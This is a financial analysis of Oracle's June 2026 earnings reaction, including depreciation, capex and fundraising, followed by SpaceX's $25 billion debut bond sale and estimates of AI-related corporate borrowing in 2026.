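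The choice noticeably affects reported profit. Oracle's computers, networking gear and other machinery at the end of May 2026 had cost $59.6 billion. Spreading that cost over six years gives $9.9 billion of depreciation a year, compared with $11.9 billion over five years. The extra $2 billion would be about 7% of Oracle's adjusted operating profit in fiscal 2026. The effect would grow as Oracle put more equipment into service, including much of the $40 billion worth that it had bought or was still installing.

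A chip can keep working long after its market price has dropped, so Oracle's cash depends more on what customers have agreed to pay than on what the chips would sell for. In the October example, the contract lasts as long as the equipment's accounting life. Even if newer chips made the old ones nearly worthless after three years, the customer would still owe $10 billion a year for three more.

However, Oracle's cloud contracts generally last one to five years, and the OpenAI contract reportedly runs for five. If the customer in the October example left after five years and Oracle could rent out the machines for only half the price in the sixth, Oracle would lose $1.5 billion that year. The contract would still have been a good one, since Oracle's total profit before tax over the six years would be $16 billion instead of $21 billion.

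With a contract this long, Oracle would lose far more if the customer stopped paying early than if the chips lasted five years instead of six. Oracle needs almost four years of full payments to cover the $39 billion of costs in the example. If the customer stopped paying after three years and nobody else wanted the chips, Oracle would be $9 billion short.

Oracle warned in its accounting policies that the return on its infrastructure depends on demand and on key customers meeting their obligations. If either weakened, Oracle might have to check whether the equipment was still worth its recorded value, and reduce that value if not. It made no significant write-downs of property in the three years to May 2026.

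### Utilization and renewals

The best evidence that chips have a long life is that customers keep paying for ones they have already used. The 97.5% utilization and 92% renewal rates that Magouyrk reported in June looked strong by that test.

But only about 29 of the 59 customers renewed. If those that renewed kept all their GPUs, they had nearly 1,000 each on average, while the 30 or so that left had only about 80 each. Small customers may have finished a short project or found a better price elsewhere. Their departure cost Oracle little, but it means the 92% depends on the decisions of a few larger customers.

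Sources differ slightly on the details. Dolphin Research's transcript gives the number of expiring GPUs as 35,000, while Moomoo's gives 30,500. Morningstar wrote that new users took all the GPUs that customers gave up, rather than most of them, within 90 days.

The utilization and renewal rates don't show what customers paid. Oracle could keep nearly all its chips busy by cutting prices, but that would lower its return. The 20% price increase on renewed and resold capacity in the following quarter is more convincing, because it suggests that AI chips don't lose most of their value within two or three years, at least while computing power is scarce.

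Magouyrk did not give the age of the expiring GPUs. The original cost of Oracle's computers and other machinery nearly doubled in fiscal 2026, from $30.3 billion to $59.6 billion, so about half of this equipment was no more than a year old. Most of Oracle's AI chips were still far from their sixth year.

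## Why did the shares fall after a strong quarter?

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash a company will produce in the future. Oracle's adjusted earnings for the quarter were $2.03 a share, about 1% of its $201.26 share price on June 10. They beat forecasts by 7 cents, or 0.03% of the price. Almost all of the price depended on the cash investors expected in later years. Good results raise a share price mainly by making investors more hopeful about those years, but a company can undo that effect by also giving them reasons to worry.

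Investors also pay less for distant cash when it looks riskier, because they want a higher return. Someone who wants 9% a year would pay $42.24 today for $100 due in ten years. At 10%, they would pay $38.55 for the same $100, or 9% less. Oracle's shares are sensitive to this because the cash investors expect is years away. Bank of America expected free cash flow to stay negative through fiscal 2029, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of America revisits Oracle stock price target after post-earnings selloff*.

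### How much of the fall was about Oracle?

The wider market does not explain Oracle's 8.5% fall on June 11, because the S&P 500 rose 1.8% that day. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/11/2026* (2026) called June 11 the market's best day in two months. The wider market may explain Oracle's 2.2% fall the day before, when the S&P 500 lost 1.6% in a sell-off of AI shares. The Independent's *How major US stock indexes fared today as Wall Street remains shaky* (2026) said one of investors' worries was that AI share prices had risen too high, too fast.

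Oracle's shares have tended to rise or fall about 1.65% for every 1% move in the market, a beta of 1.65 (MarketBeat, 2026). On that basis they should have gained nearly 3% on June 11. They fell short of that by about 11 percentage points, or roughly $66 billion of market value, compared with the $50 billion that Oracle actually lost. The $66 billion is an estimate, because beta is a rough average of past behavior.

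The Nasdaq composite rose 2.5%, but chipmakers led the rally, so the index is a poor guide to how the other big cloud companies did, even though Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are among its largest members. If investors had suddenly come to doubt demand for AI, shares in the chipmakers whose equipment Oracle was planning to buy should have fallen too. Instead, an index of chip shares rose 7.9%. This is limited evidence, because the rally may have had other causes. CommBank's *Wall St indexes jump as strikes against Iran cancelled* (2026) attributed it mainly to the news about Iran, and one fund manager it quoted thought shares had simply fallen too far beforehand.

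Investors valued Oracle less on June 11, after the report, than they had before it. The results, the fundraising plan and the spending forecast all came out on the same evening, so we can't tell from the share price how much each contributed to the fall. The fall also doesn't prove that the sellers were right. Oracle's shares regained about a third of their loss before the close, although its prospects had hardly changed in those few hours.

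### What investors learned on June 10

Only some of the bad news was new.

| | What investors already knew or expected | What Oracle said on June 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 revenue | Oracle's forecast of $90bn; analysts' average of $88.9bn | Forecast confirmed |
| Fiscal 2027 adjusted earnings per share | Analysts' average of $8.01 | $8.05 |
| Fiscal 2027 capex | Analysts' averages of $68bn to $72bn | $90bn to $95bn reported, about $70bn net |
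| New money | $20bn share sale, announced in February | About $20bn more, in debt, shares or both |
| Gross margin | Already falling | Another fall in fiscal 2027 |
| RPO | $553bn in February; forecasts of $593bn to $596bn for May | $638bn |
| OpenAI | Reported contract worth $300bn | No new terms |

Investors had known about the $20 billion share sale for four months, so it can't explain a sudden fall by itself. Neither can Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, which they also already knew about. Either could still have made investors react more strongly to the new information.

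### More spending for the same revenue

The spending forecast was the biggest unwelcome surprise. Oracle's forecast for reported capex was $22 billion to $27 billion above LSEG's average forecast, although customers and manufacturers would cover most of the difference. *ORCL Stock Tumbles 10% Despite Earnings Beat* (Jain, 2026) reports that Bernstein's analysts also thought investors were worried about the spending and fundraising rather than the quarter's results.

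But the extra spending in fiscal 2027 is too small to explain the whole fall. Even if Oracle paid the full $27 billion itself and wasted all of it, the loss would be less than half of the estimated $66 billion fall. Investors probably also expected higher spending in later years, or wanted a higher return for the risk. They had some reason to expect higher spending, since Oracle had just overshot its $50 billion forecast for fiscal 2026. Analysts at Melius Research told clients it was "hard to know if Oracle can stick to this capex plan" if OpenAI and its rival Anthropic brought it more business, Reuters reported.

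*Oracle sharply lower after earnings* (2026), a market note published that morning, offered a different explanation. It suggested that investors were probably most disappointed that Oracle had only confirmed its $90 billion revenue forecast, rather than raising it after so much building. The forecast was slightly above what analysts expected, so it was not bad news on its own. But Oracle now planned to spend much more that year and expected no more revenue than it had already forecast.

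More revenue may follow in fiscal 2028, but Oracle has to spend the money first. Oracle also raised its capex forecast in September 2025, by about $10 billion, yet its shares reached a record high that month. It had just reported $317 billion of additional RPO. Investors evidently accept higher spending when they expect enough revenue to come with it.

In June, Oracle's RPO was about $45 billion higher than analysts expected. At a gross margin of 35%, the middle of Oracle's target range for AI infrastructure, the extra $45 billion would produce about $16 billion in profit before overhead and tax, spread over several years. That gain is small compared with Oracle's market value of $579 billion.

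### New shares and new debt

Selling new shares does not automatically make the existing ones worth less. If a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares and sells 10 more at $10 each, it is then worth $1,100 and has 110 shares, still worth $10 each. Existing owners lose only if the company sells the shares for less than they are worth or spends the money badly. If Oracle raised the additional $20 billion entirely by selling shares and got nothing for the money, existing owners would lose a little over 3%. Even then, dilution from the newly announced money would explain well under half of the fall.

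If Oracle borrowed the $20 billion instead, its debt would rise by about 15%. Each dollar would come from either new shares or new debt, so counting the full costs of both dilution and extra debt as reasons for the fall would count the same money twice. Oracle also planned to raise less in fiscal 2027 than it had the year before.

Russ Mould, investment director at the British investment platform AJ Bell, made a better argument for why the fundraising mattered. He thought Oracle was "more at the mercy of markets" because it had less cash than the hyperscalers, BNN Bloomberg reported. Mould thought investors were balking at another $40 billion, although half of that was already known. His point about dependence on markets applies even if investors expected the full amount. A larger building program would hurt Oracle more if lenders or shareholders lost patience halfway through.

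### Lower margins

Maxson's forecast of a lower gross margin also contributed to the fall. Stifel, an investment bank, thought her comments implied a bigger decline than analysts had assumed, according to StockStory's *Why Oracle (ORCL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026). The latest quarter's margin was already slightly below forecasts, at 65.2% compared with more than 66%, according to Dolphin Research. Citizens JMP Securities, another investment bank, told clients that the faster building program was reducing near-term margins and raising questions about spending, funding and returns.

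On revenue of $90 billion, each percentage point of gross margin is worth $900 million a year. After tax at 20%, that is about 25 cents a share, or 3% of the earnings Oracle forecast for fiscal 2027. If gross margin fell two or three points more than expected, earnings would be about 6% to 9% below that forecast.

Yet Oracle's earnings forecast was 4 cents higher than analysts' average. If Stifel was right about the gross margin, Oracle must have expected to save more on other costs than analysts did. The Miami Herald article on Bank of America reported that Oracle had laid off 30,000 employees two months earlier. A company can't repeat such savings every year, and investors may care more about what a data center earns than about staff savings. The margin forecast is therefore a plausible reason for the fall only if investors doubted that margins would recover as the new sites filled up.

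### OpenAI and traditional software

SiliconANGLE reported that Bank of America's analysts estimated OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's RPO. The reported value of OpenAI's contract implies a slightly lower share, 47%. Rebecca Wettemann, the industry analyst who expected Oracle's margins to improve, still thought the company had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket", and she no longer considered OpenAI the clear leader in AI.

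Nothing Oracle reported on June 10 increased its dependence on OpenAI. Guggenheim Securities thought the results suggested less customer concentration, because four customers had each signed for at least $8 billion. Doubts about OpenAI therefore don't explain the timing of the fall well. But they help explain why investors might distrust a bigger spending plan, since the extra equipment would be worth much less to Oracle if OpenAI, its largest customer, couldn't pay.

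The older software business was another long-standing worry. Reuters said it was under pressure from the same AI tools that Oracle hopes to run in its cloud. On the June call, Raimo Lenschow, an analyst at Barclays, asked about investors' fears for software and noted that growth in Oracle's applications had slowed a little. Mike Sicilia, Oracle's other chief executive, replied that some customers had delayed decisions a couple of quarters earlier but were no longer doing so. He said deferred revenue from cloud applications, which is money already billed for services Oracle has yet to provide, had grown 16%, compared with 10% growth in sales, according to Moomoo's transcript.

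Oracle's software revenue missed one average forecast by an amount equal to about 0.3% of its total revenue, a very small miss for such a large fall. A fund of software shares was down 1.7% an hour into trading on June 11. *Oracle sharply lower after earnings* attributed that decline to Oracle's report, so it looks more like a result of Oracle's fall than a cause.

### Were the shares too expensive?

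Oracle's shares had risen quickly before the report. They fell below $150 in April and gained 39.9% in May, according to finanzen.at's *Why Oracle Stock Zoomed 39.9% Higher in May* (2026). Much of the rise came in a few days. Miami Herald's *5-star analyst resets Oracle stock price target* reported that the price went from $190.96 on May 27 to $244.58 on June 2, up 28%. Half an hour before the market closed on June 10, *Oracle earnings preview* (2026) warned that the shares faced "elevated expectations".

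By then the price had dropped 18% from June 2. The June 11 close, about $184, was lower than the price before the late-May jump. This fits the idea that some buyers had bet on a spectacular report and sold when it was only good. But $201.26 was also 42% below the shares' twelve-month high, so whether Oracle looked expensive depended on which earlier price you compared it with.

Oracle's price-to-earnings ratio was slightly below Amazon's and well above Microsoft's, according to LSEG. The ratio divides a company's share price by its expected profit per share, here over the next twelve months.

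| | Price divided by expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 25.2 |
| Oracle | 24.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.5 |

Oracle's price-to-earnings ratio implies expected earnings of about $8.19 a share. If that estimate stayed the same, the ratio fell to about 22.5 by the close on June 11. interactive investor considered the shares "not obviously cheap" because the ratio was above its three- and ten-year averages.

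The comparison makes Oracle look better than it should, because the ratio doesn't reflect its negative free cash flow or the amount of its debt, though it does account for interest. Oracle's net debt of $97.6 billion was equal to 17% of its market value on June 10. An investor paying almost the same multiple for Oracle as for Amazon was accepting more financial risk, presumably in return for faster growth. That price made the shares vulnerable to disappointing news, even if it didn't cause the fall.

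### The fall in December 2025

Oracle's shares fell 11% to $198.85 on December 11, 2025, the day after the company raised its forecast for capital spending in fiscal 2026 by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. Ford and King reported that it had spent about $12 billion on equipment in the latest quarter, compared with a forecast of $8.25 billion.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on the next trading day | 11% | 8.5% |
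| Capex forecast | Raised by $15bn to about $50bn | $90bn to $95bn, against expectations of $68bn to $72bn |
| Revenue forecast for the same fiscal year | Unchanged at $67bn | Unchanged at $90bn |
| RPO | $523bn, against a forecast of $519bn | $638bn, against forecasts of $593bn to $596bn |
| Cloud revenue | Slightly below forecasts | Slightly below forecasts |
| Shares before the report | Down about a third from their September high | Up sharply in May, then down 18% from June 2 |

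The December fall makes the recent surge in the shares and the $20 billion share sale look less important as explanations for June. Before the December report, the shares had been falling for three months and Oracle hadn't yet announced the sale. On both occasions, Oracle planned to spend much more than investors expected and left its revenue forecast for the year unchanged. Mark Murphy, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, wrote in December that investors kept expecting extra spending to produce extra revenue "faster than the current reality".

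Investors were also worried about Oracle's debt in December, when the yearly cost of insuring it against default for five years rose to about 1.41% of the amount insured, the highest since April 2009. The two falls suggest that investors objected mainly to Oracle spending on data centers long before the revenue arrived, and to its need for outside funding in the meantime. This evidence is limited, because there were only two falls and doubts about OpenAI were also growing before the December report.

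### Why many analysts still recommended the shares

Several analysts raised their price targets, which are estimates of what a share should be worth, usually about a year from now. Morningstar's figure is its estimate of what the share is worth today.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Guggenheim | $400 | $400 |
| Bernstein | $319 | $325 |
| Bank of America | $240 | $240 |
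| Piper Sandler | $210 | $225 |
| BMO Capital Markets | $200 | $220 |
| Morningstar | $220 | $207 |

The increases in price targets were small, and some were probably overdue. BMO, for example, recommended the shares even though its old target was slightly below their June 10 price. Royal Bank of Canada was more neutral, with a target only about 6% above the previous close, according to another MarketBeat (2026) report. Even before the fall, analysts as a group were more optimistic than the market. Of the 41 that MarketBeat counted, 32 recommended buying, and the average target of $271.29 was 35% above the June 10 price.

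Guggenheim saw "no apparently good reason" for the fall and urged clients to buy aggressively. It cited the new customers and revenue guidance for the next quarter that it considered better than expected. The guidance argument is weak because the middle of Oracle's range matched the average forecast. Bernstein thought Oracle was on course for its fiscal 2030 targets but doubted that the report would win over skeptics soon. Piper Sandler had become more confident that Oracle could protect its margins as costs rose, and Citi saw "more positives than negatives" despite the pressure on margins.

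Tal Liani of Bank of America dismissed the fall as "noise" compared with the growth of the infrastructure business, and expected margin pressure to ease as the new data centers filled up. J.P. Morgan called the spending a necessary trade-off for faster growth. It thought steady demand would support the shares as long as Oracle's cloud business kept growing faster than those of the largest hyperscalers. The bank also warned that Oracle still had to build the sites, keep winning contracts and manage its debt.

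Morningstar cut its estimate of the shares' value by 6%, mainly because the higher capex forecast reduced the free cash flow in its model. It was "of two minds" about the spending because of the strain on Oracle's balance sheet. It still thought the shares were moderately undervalued after they fell. Its $207 estimate was 26 times expected earnings for fiscal 2027, a ratio it expected to fall to 15 by fiscal 2030 as profits grew. The estimate therefore relies heavily on profits several years away. Morningstar rated its uncertainty "Very High", partly because it couldn't be sure of long-term demand from customers such as OpenAI.

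Spending less might not have solved the problem. Melius expected Oracle's competitors to keep building and thought they could take business from Oracle if it slowed down.

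## Why did SpaceX borrow $20 billion or more just after its record share sale?

On June 22, 2026, eleven days after Oracle's shares fell, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX began its first sale of investment-grade bonds, borrowing $25 billion. It had just raised about $86 billion in the largest-ever initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public).

SpaceX needed about $20 billion of the money to repay a bridge loan, a short-term bank loan that a company plans to repay by selling bonds or shares later. The bridge loan had replaced the debts of two of Elon Musk's other companies, the social network X and the AI developer xAI. Only about $5 billion was new borrowing. Refinancing the loan with bonds allowed SpaceX to keep the cash from its share sale for other things, mainly AI data centers.

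### Why a rocket company needed money for AI

SpaceX acquired xAI, which already owned X, in February 2026. xAI develops the Grok AI models and runs two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, which together have about one gigawatt of computing capacity. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, shows how the company's three businesses performed from January to March 2026.

| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capex |
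|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets) | $0.62bn | −$0.66bn | $1.05bn |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink satellite internet) | $3.26bn | $1.19bn | $1.33bn |
| AI (including X) | $0.82bn | −$2.47bn | $7.72bn |
| Total | $4.69bn | −$1.94bn | $10.11bn |

AI accounted for 17% of SpaceX's revenue and 76% of its capital expenditure. The company's net loss for the quarter was $4.28 billion, more than twice its operating loss. Interest cost $0.7 billion, and other expenses came to $1.9 billion, mainly from paying off old debt early and a fall in the value of the company's digital assets. Part of the loss was therefore unlikely to recur every quarter.

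In three months, operating cash flow was only $1.0 billion and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Free cash flow was minus $14.0 billion in all of 2025 and minus $5.4 billion in 2024.

Without its AI business, SpaceX would have earned nearly enough in 2025 to cover its capital spending. The space and connectivity businesses together earned $7.8 billion before depreciation, share awards and one-time charges, and had $8.0 billion in capital spending. The AI business lost $1.2 billion on the same measure and had $12.7 billion in capital spending. SpaceX warned investors that this spending would take several years to produce steady earnings.

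Like Oracle, SpaceX rents computing power to other companies. It has contracts worth about $75 billion in total with Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX taps the bond market for the first time to fund AI*. On the day it launched the bond sale, it also announced a deal with the AI startup Reflection that could bring in $6.3 billion. By comparison, SpaceX's AI business had only $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, most of it from X's advertising and from subscriptions. The contracts had little effect on revenue by the end of March, and the prospectus attributes the AI business's first-quarter growth almost entirely to Grok and X subscriptions.

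### The debts of X and xAI

The oldest of the debts dates from 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, now X, and put about $12.5 billion of debt on the company. The banks that arranged the loans could not sell them to investors until 2025, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. xAI acquired X in March 2025 and borrowed another $5 billion three months later. Its lenders wanted about 12% a year on the fixed-rate part, which shows how risky they considered the company.

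In March 2026, SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from a group of banks under the bridge loan. It used the money to pay off two of X's loans and three of xAI's debts, which totaled about $17.5 billion. The old debts had interest rates as high as 12.5%. The bridge loan's rate was 4.58% at the end of March, or about $900 million a year in interest, roughly half what Musk's companies had been paying. The banks accepted a much lower rate because all of SpaceX, including Starlink, was now responsible for repaying the debt.

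Some reports of the bond sale mention debt of $29.1 billion. According to the prospectus, that was the total SpaceX and its subsidiaries owed on March 31, including the $20 billion bridge loan. Most of the other $9.1 billion came from deals in which SpaceX had sold AI equipment to investors and leased it back. These deals did not meet the accounting rules for a true sale, so SpaceX recorded the cash it received as debt.

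### The share sale

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The previous record holder, the oil company Saudi Aramco, had raised $29.4 billion. The banks then used an option from SpaceX to buy 83.3 million more shares at the same price, which added $11.2 billion and brought the total to about $86 billion. News reports give either $75 billion or $86 billion, depending on whether they count the extra shares.

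SpaceX told bond investors that it held about $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets on June 19. At the end of March it had held $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities.

### How $20 billion of bonds became $25 billion

All three large rating agencies gave SpaceX an investment-grade rating on June 18. Moody's rated it Baa1 and Fitch rated it BBB+, which are equivalent and three steps above junk. S&P rated it BBB, which is one step lower and was also its rating for Oracle at the time.

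SpaceX set out on June 22 to borrow at least $20 billion. Orders reached about $89 billion, and the next day it settled on $25 billion. *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*, published by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, calls this the largest first sale of investment-grade bonds ever. Only large institutions and investors outside the United States could buy the bonds. The amounts and coupons below come from SpaceX (2026).

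| Due | Amount | Coupon | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0bn | 5.350% | $375m |
| 2033 | $6.0bn | 5.650% | $339m |
| 2036 | $6.0bn | 5.875% | $353m |
| 2046 | $2.5bn | 6.600% | $165m |
| 2056 | $3.5bn | 6.650% | $233m |
| Total | $25.0bn | 5.86% on average | $1,464m |

SpaceX said it would use the $25 billion bond sale to repay the bridge loan in full and pay fees, and would keep the rest for general purposes. Repaying the loan accounts for 80% of the sale, leaving 20%, or $5 billion before fees, as new borrowing. About $17.5 billion of the $25 billion ultimately replaced the old debts of X and xAI, so headlines that described the bonds as funding for AI were only partly right.

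### Why borrow with $100.8 billion in the bank?

SpaceX had enough cash to repay the bridge loan five times over. The loan was not due until September 2027, and SpaceX could have extended it to March 2028 for a fee, but the loan agreement required SpaceX to put any IPO proceeds toward repayment within six months of receiving them. It could avoid using that cash only by repaying the banks from another source first, according to Reuters' *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026). Without the bonds, SpaceX would have had to pay the banks about $20 billion of the share sale proceeds by December 2026.

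SpaceX had other uses for the money from its share sale. Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated that its free cash flow could be minus $28 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion*. At the first quarter's rate, the shortfall would be about $36 billion a year, and $20 billion would cover almost seven months of it. SpaceX had also agreed to spend up to $8.5 billion in cash on radio spectrum for its satellites.

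At the bonds' average coupon, SpaceX pays about $1.17 billion a year in interest on $20 billion, around $250 million more than it would at the bridge loan's March rate. In exchange, it repays no principal on the bonds until 2031, when only $7 billion is due. The coupons are also fixed, while the loan's rate could have risen with market interest rates or after a downgrade.

It also helps to borrow before you need the money, because lenders offer better terms to a company with $100 billion in the bank than to one that has nearly run out. Quartz reported that during the IPO, finance chief Bret Johnsen and president Gwynne Shotwell indicated to investors that SpaceX would raise future money through debt instead of new shares. An investment-grade rating gives SpaceX access to a bond market of about $8 trillion, compared with $3 trillion for junk bonds and similar loans, according to Outlook Business'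 *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

### The case for investment grade, and the objections

The rating agencies based their ratings mainly on SpaceX's older businesses. They cited its dominance in rocket launches and Starlink's roughly 12 million subscribers, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. Moody's also considered the company's strategic value to the US government. Starlink and the rest of the connectivity business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, three times the yearly interest on the new bonds.

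SpaceX also had far more cash than debt. Its debt comes to about $34 billion, counting its March debt plus the $25 billion of bonds, minus the bridge loan. Its cash comes to about $106 billion, counting its June cash plus the $5 billion of new money. SpaceX could have repaid all its debt and had about $72 billion left, whereas Oracle had far more debt than cash.

However, the AI business lost more in 2025 than Starlink earned, and SpaceX intended to spend the cash. S&P expected free cash flow to stay negative through at least 2030 and the shortfall to grow in the near term. Moody's said the rating was limited by the size of the AI program and uncertainty over how much money it would make. Quartz (2026) put SpaceX's losses since its founding in 2002 at $41.3 billion.

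Timothy Horan, an analyst at Oppenheimer, forecast that SpaceX's net debt (debt minus cash) would exceed $400 billion by 2031, more than three times Oracle's. Starting from $72 billion of net cash, SpaceX would have to spend about $470 billion more than it brought in, or roughly $85 billion to $95 billion a year, about three times KeyBanc's estimate for 2026. The forecast therefore assumes much faster construction, which SpaceX could slow if lenders or customers lost interest. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it may cut data center spending if its needs grow more slowly than expected.

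Lenders would have little say in that decision. Musk controls roughly 85% of the votes, according to 1440, and the agencies named his control as a concern. The bridge loan's history shows why this matters to lenders. SpaceX became responsible for Twitter's debts because Musk merged his companies, and money from SpaceX's bondholders has now refinanced those debts. Days after the IPO, SpaceX also agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and it could use cash for another acquisition.

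### What bond buyers thought

Investors ordered more than three times as many bonds as SpaceX sold, but they wanted extra interest. A bond's spread is the difference between its yield, the yearly return at its current price, and the yield of US government bonds (Treasuries) of the same length. It mostly pays investors for the borrower's risk. SpaceX's ten-year bonds had a spread of 1.4 percentage points. That was about 0.4 points more than the average for companies with similar ratings, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), and about half a point more than for the chipmaker Intel.

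Grant Nachman, the investment chief at Shorecliff Asset Management, told Quartz why a company worth trillions still had to pay this much to borrow: "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." If SpaceX's AI business succeeds, its shares could multiply in value, but bondholders will receive only interest and their principal. If the business fails, shareholders and bondholders could both lose money.

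Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026) reported that the shortest bonds drew the most interest. This preference is reasonable because the cash from the share sale makes it likely that SpaceX can repay its lenders in 2031, but is little indication of whether it can do so in 2056.

The bonds lost value quickly. By late June 25, two days after SpaceX set the terms and before the sale had settled, investors had paper losses of about $305 million compared with Treasuries, or about 1.2% of the amount borrowed, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). One large dealer was quoting the 2056 bonds at a spread up to 0.28 percentage points wider than the original 1.75. An increase of that size lowers the price of a 30-year bond with this coupon by about $3.50 per $100. Traders could not recall another recent sale that had weakened so sharply. Tony Trzcinka,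 a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, had expected some weakening but not that much, according to VermögensZentrum's *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation*.

The losses suggest that the banks set the interest rates slightly too low for a sale of this size. They do not mean that investors expected SpaceX to default, since even the wider spread on the 2056 bonds was only about 2 percentage points.

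### What shareholders thought

SpaceX's shares fell 16% on June 22, to $154.60, after it announced the bond sale. Over three trading days they lost 23%, or more than $600 billion of market value, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Falls for Third Day, Erases $600 Billion in Market Value* (2026). They recovered slightly the next day and were still above the $135 IPO price.

The bond sale cannot explain much of this fall. The shares lost roughly $400 billion in value on June 22 alone, twenty times the minimum that SpaceX was trying to borrow, and most of the borrowing replaced an existing loan. SpaceX had already said in its prospectus that it might refinance the loan with bonds. The shares had also begun falling the week before, after surging to $225 in their first days of trading. Investors may have taken the sale as a sign of much heavier borrowing to come, but many had probably just decided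 that the shares were too expensive.

### How the reception compared with Oracle's

Oracle had sold the same amount of bonds, $25 billion, in February 2026, with the same five lengths among them.

| Approximate life of the bond | Oracle, February 2026 | SpaceX, June 2026 | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.95% | 5.350% | +0.40 |
| 7 years | 5.35% | 5.650% | +0.30 |
| 10 years | 5.70% | 5.875% | +0.18 |
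| 20 years | 6.55% | 6.600% | +0.05 |
| 30 years | 6.70% | 6.650% | −0.05 |

SpaceX paid more interest than Oracle on short-term bonds and almost the same on long-term ones. The two bond sales were four months apart, and general interest rates can move a lot in that time, so the coupons alone are not enough to tell which company lenders trusted more. In both sales, buyers placed very large orders, insisted on high interest, and then saw the bonds lose value.

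Oracle and SpaceX gave lenders different reasons to worry. Oracle's operating cash flow in its latest fiscal year was nearly five times SpaceX's in 2025, but Oracle was already deep in debt and needed outside money, while SpaceX had enough cash reserves to last for years at its current rate of spending. Oracle's lenders depend mainly on customers such as OpenAI paying their bills. SpaceX's lenders can rely on its reserves at first, and later on Starlink and on AI contracts that have barely begun to bring in revenue.

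Shareholders sold both Oracle and SpaceX shares, and each company lost more market value than the amount of money involved. But Oracle's shareholders had just learned of a bigger spending plan, while SpaceX's bond sale revealed no such change. The fall in Oracle's shares is therefore better evidence of what investors think about borrowing for AI.

### Borrowing again in October

SpaceX borrowed again four months later, this time entirely for AI. On October 26, Musk said it had completed $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs that would arrive in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). The money came from private credit firms, investment funds that lend directly to companies, and *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) describes the arrangement as a leasing deal for the chips.

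The most expensive part of the new debt will cost up to 8.75% a year, compared with 6.65% on the most expensive June bonds. Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*, attributed the difference of about 2 percentage points to growing fears about AI. Some of it may also arise because SpaceX can repay most of the new debt early, a right lenders usually charge extra for, and because private credit tends to cost more than public bonds. But fears about AI had already made the deal more expensive while SpaceX was still negotiating it, according to DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*.

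Once SpaceX draws the full $40 billion, its debt will be more than double the roughly $34 billion it owed after the June sale.

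## How large is the wave of AI borrowing, and who carries the risk?

Oracle and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026. The chip designer Nvidia had sold the same amount shortly before SpaceX began its sale, according to The Next Web. In a November report, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), estimated that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year by October to pay for AI computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

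The largest technology companies can probably repay their own debts. Losses are more likely to begin with weaker borrowers, such as data center developers and small cloud companies, whose lenders often rely on rent or guarantees from the large technology companies.

### Counting the debt

On June 10, the day Oracle published its results, Morgan Stanley forecast nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. It had counted nearly $236 billion issued by the end of May, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). JPMorgan's corporate bond analysts counted only $165 billion about two weeks later, Axios reported. That was still $27 billion more than in all of 2025, and the analysts called data centers the biggest cause of the year's near-record debt sales.

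The banks' figures differ because they count different things, and later estimates differ even more. In the table, the Vanguard figure comes from Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* and the Goldman Sachs figure from 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). The worldwide bond count comes from 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026), and the Bank of England's forecast from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

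| Estimate | Period in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | to May 31 | $236bn | AI-related debt worldwide |
| JPMorgan | to mid-June | $165bn | Hyperscalers, data centers and chip companies |
| Goldman Sachs | to July | $489bn | AI-related debt, about 40% of it from hyperscalers |
| Vanguard | to July 31 | $132bn | Bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
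| Worldwide bond count | to late October | $368bn | Bonds of hyperscalers and data center developers |
| Federal Reserve | to October | over $680bn | Debt for advanced computing, including some private sales |
| Bank of England | full-year forecast | over $305bn | AI-related bonds of hyperscalers |

The Fed's total is the largest but still incomplete. It includes public bond sales and private ones open only to large institutions, but not debt that a borrower places directly with a few investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Much private credit is placed directly in this way.

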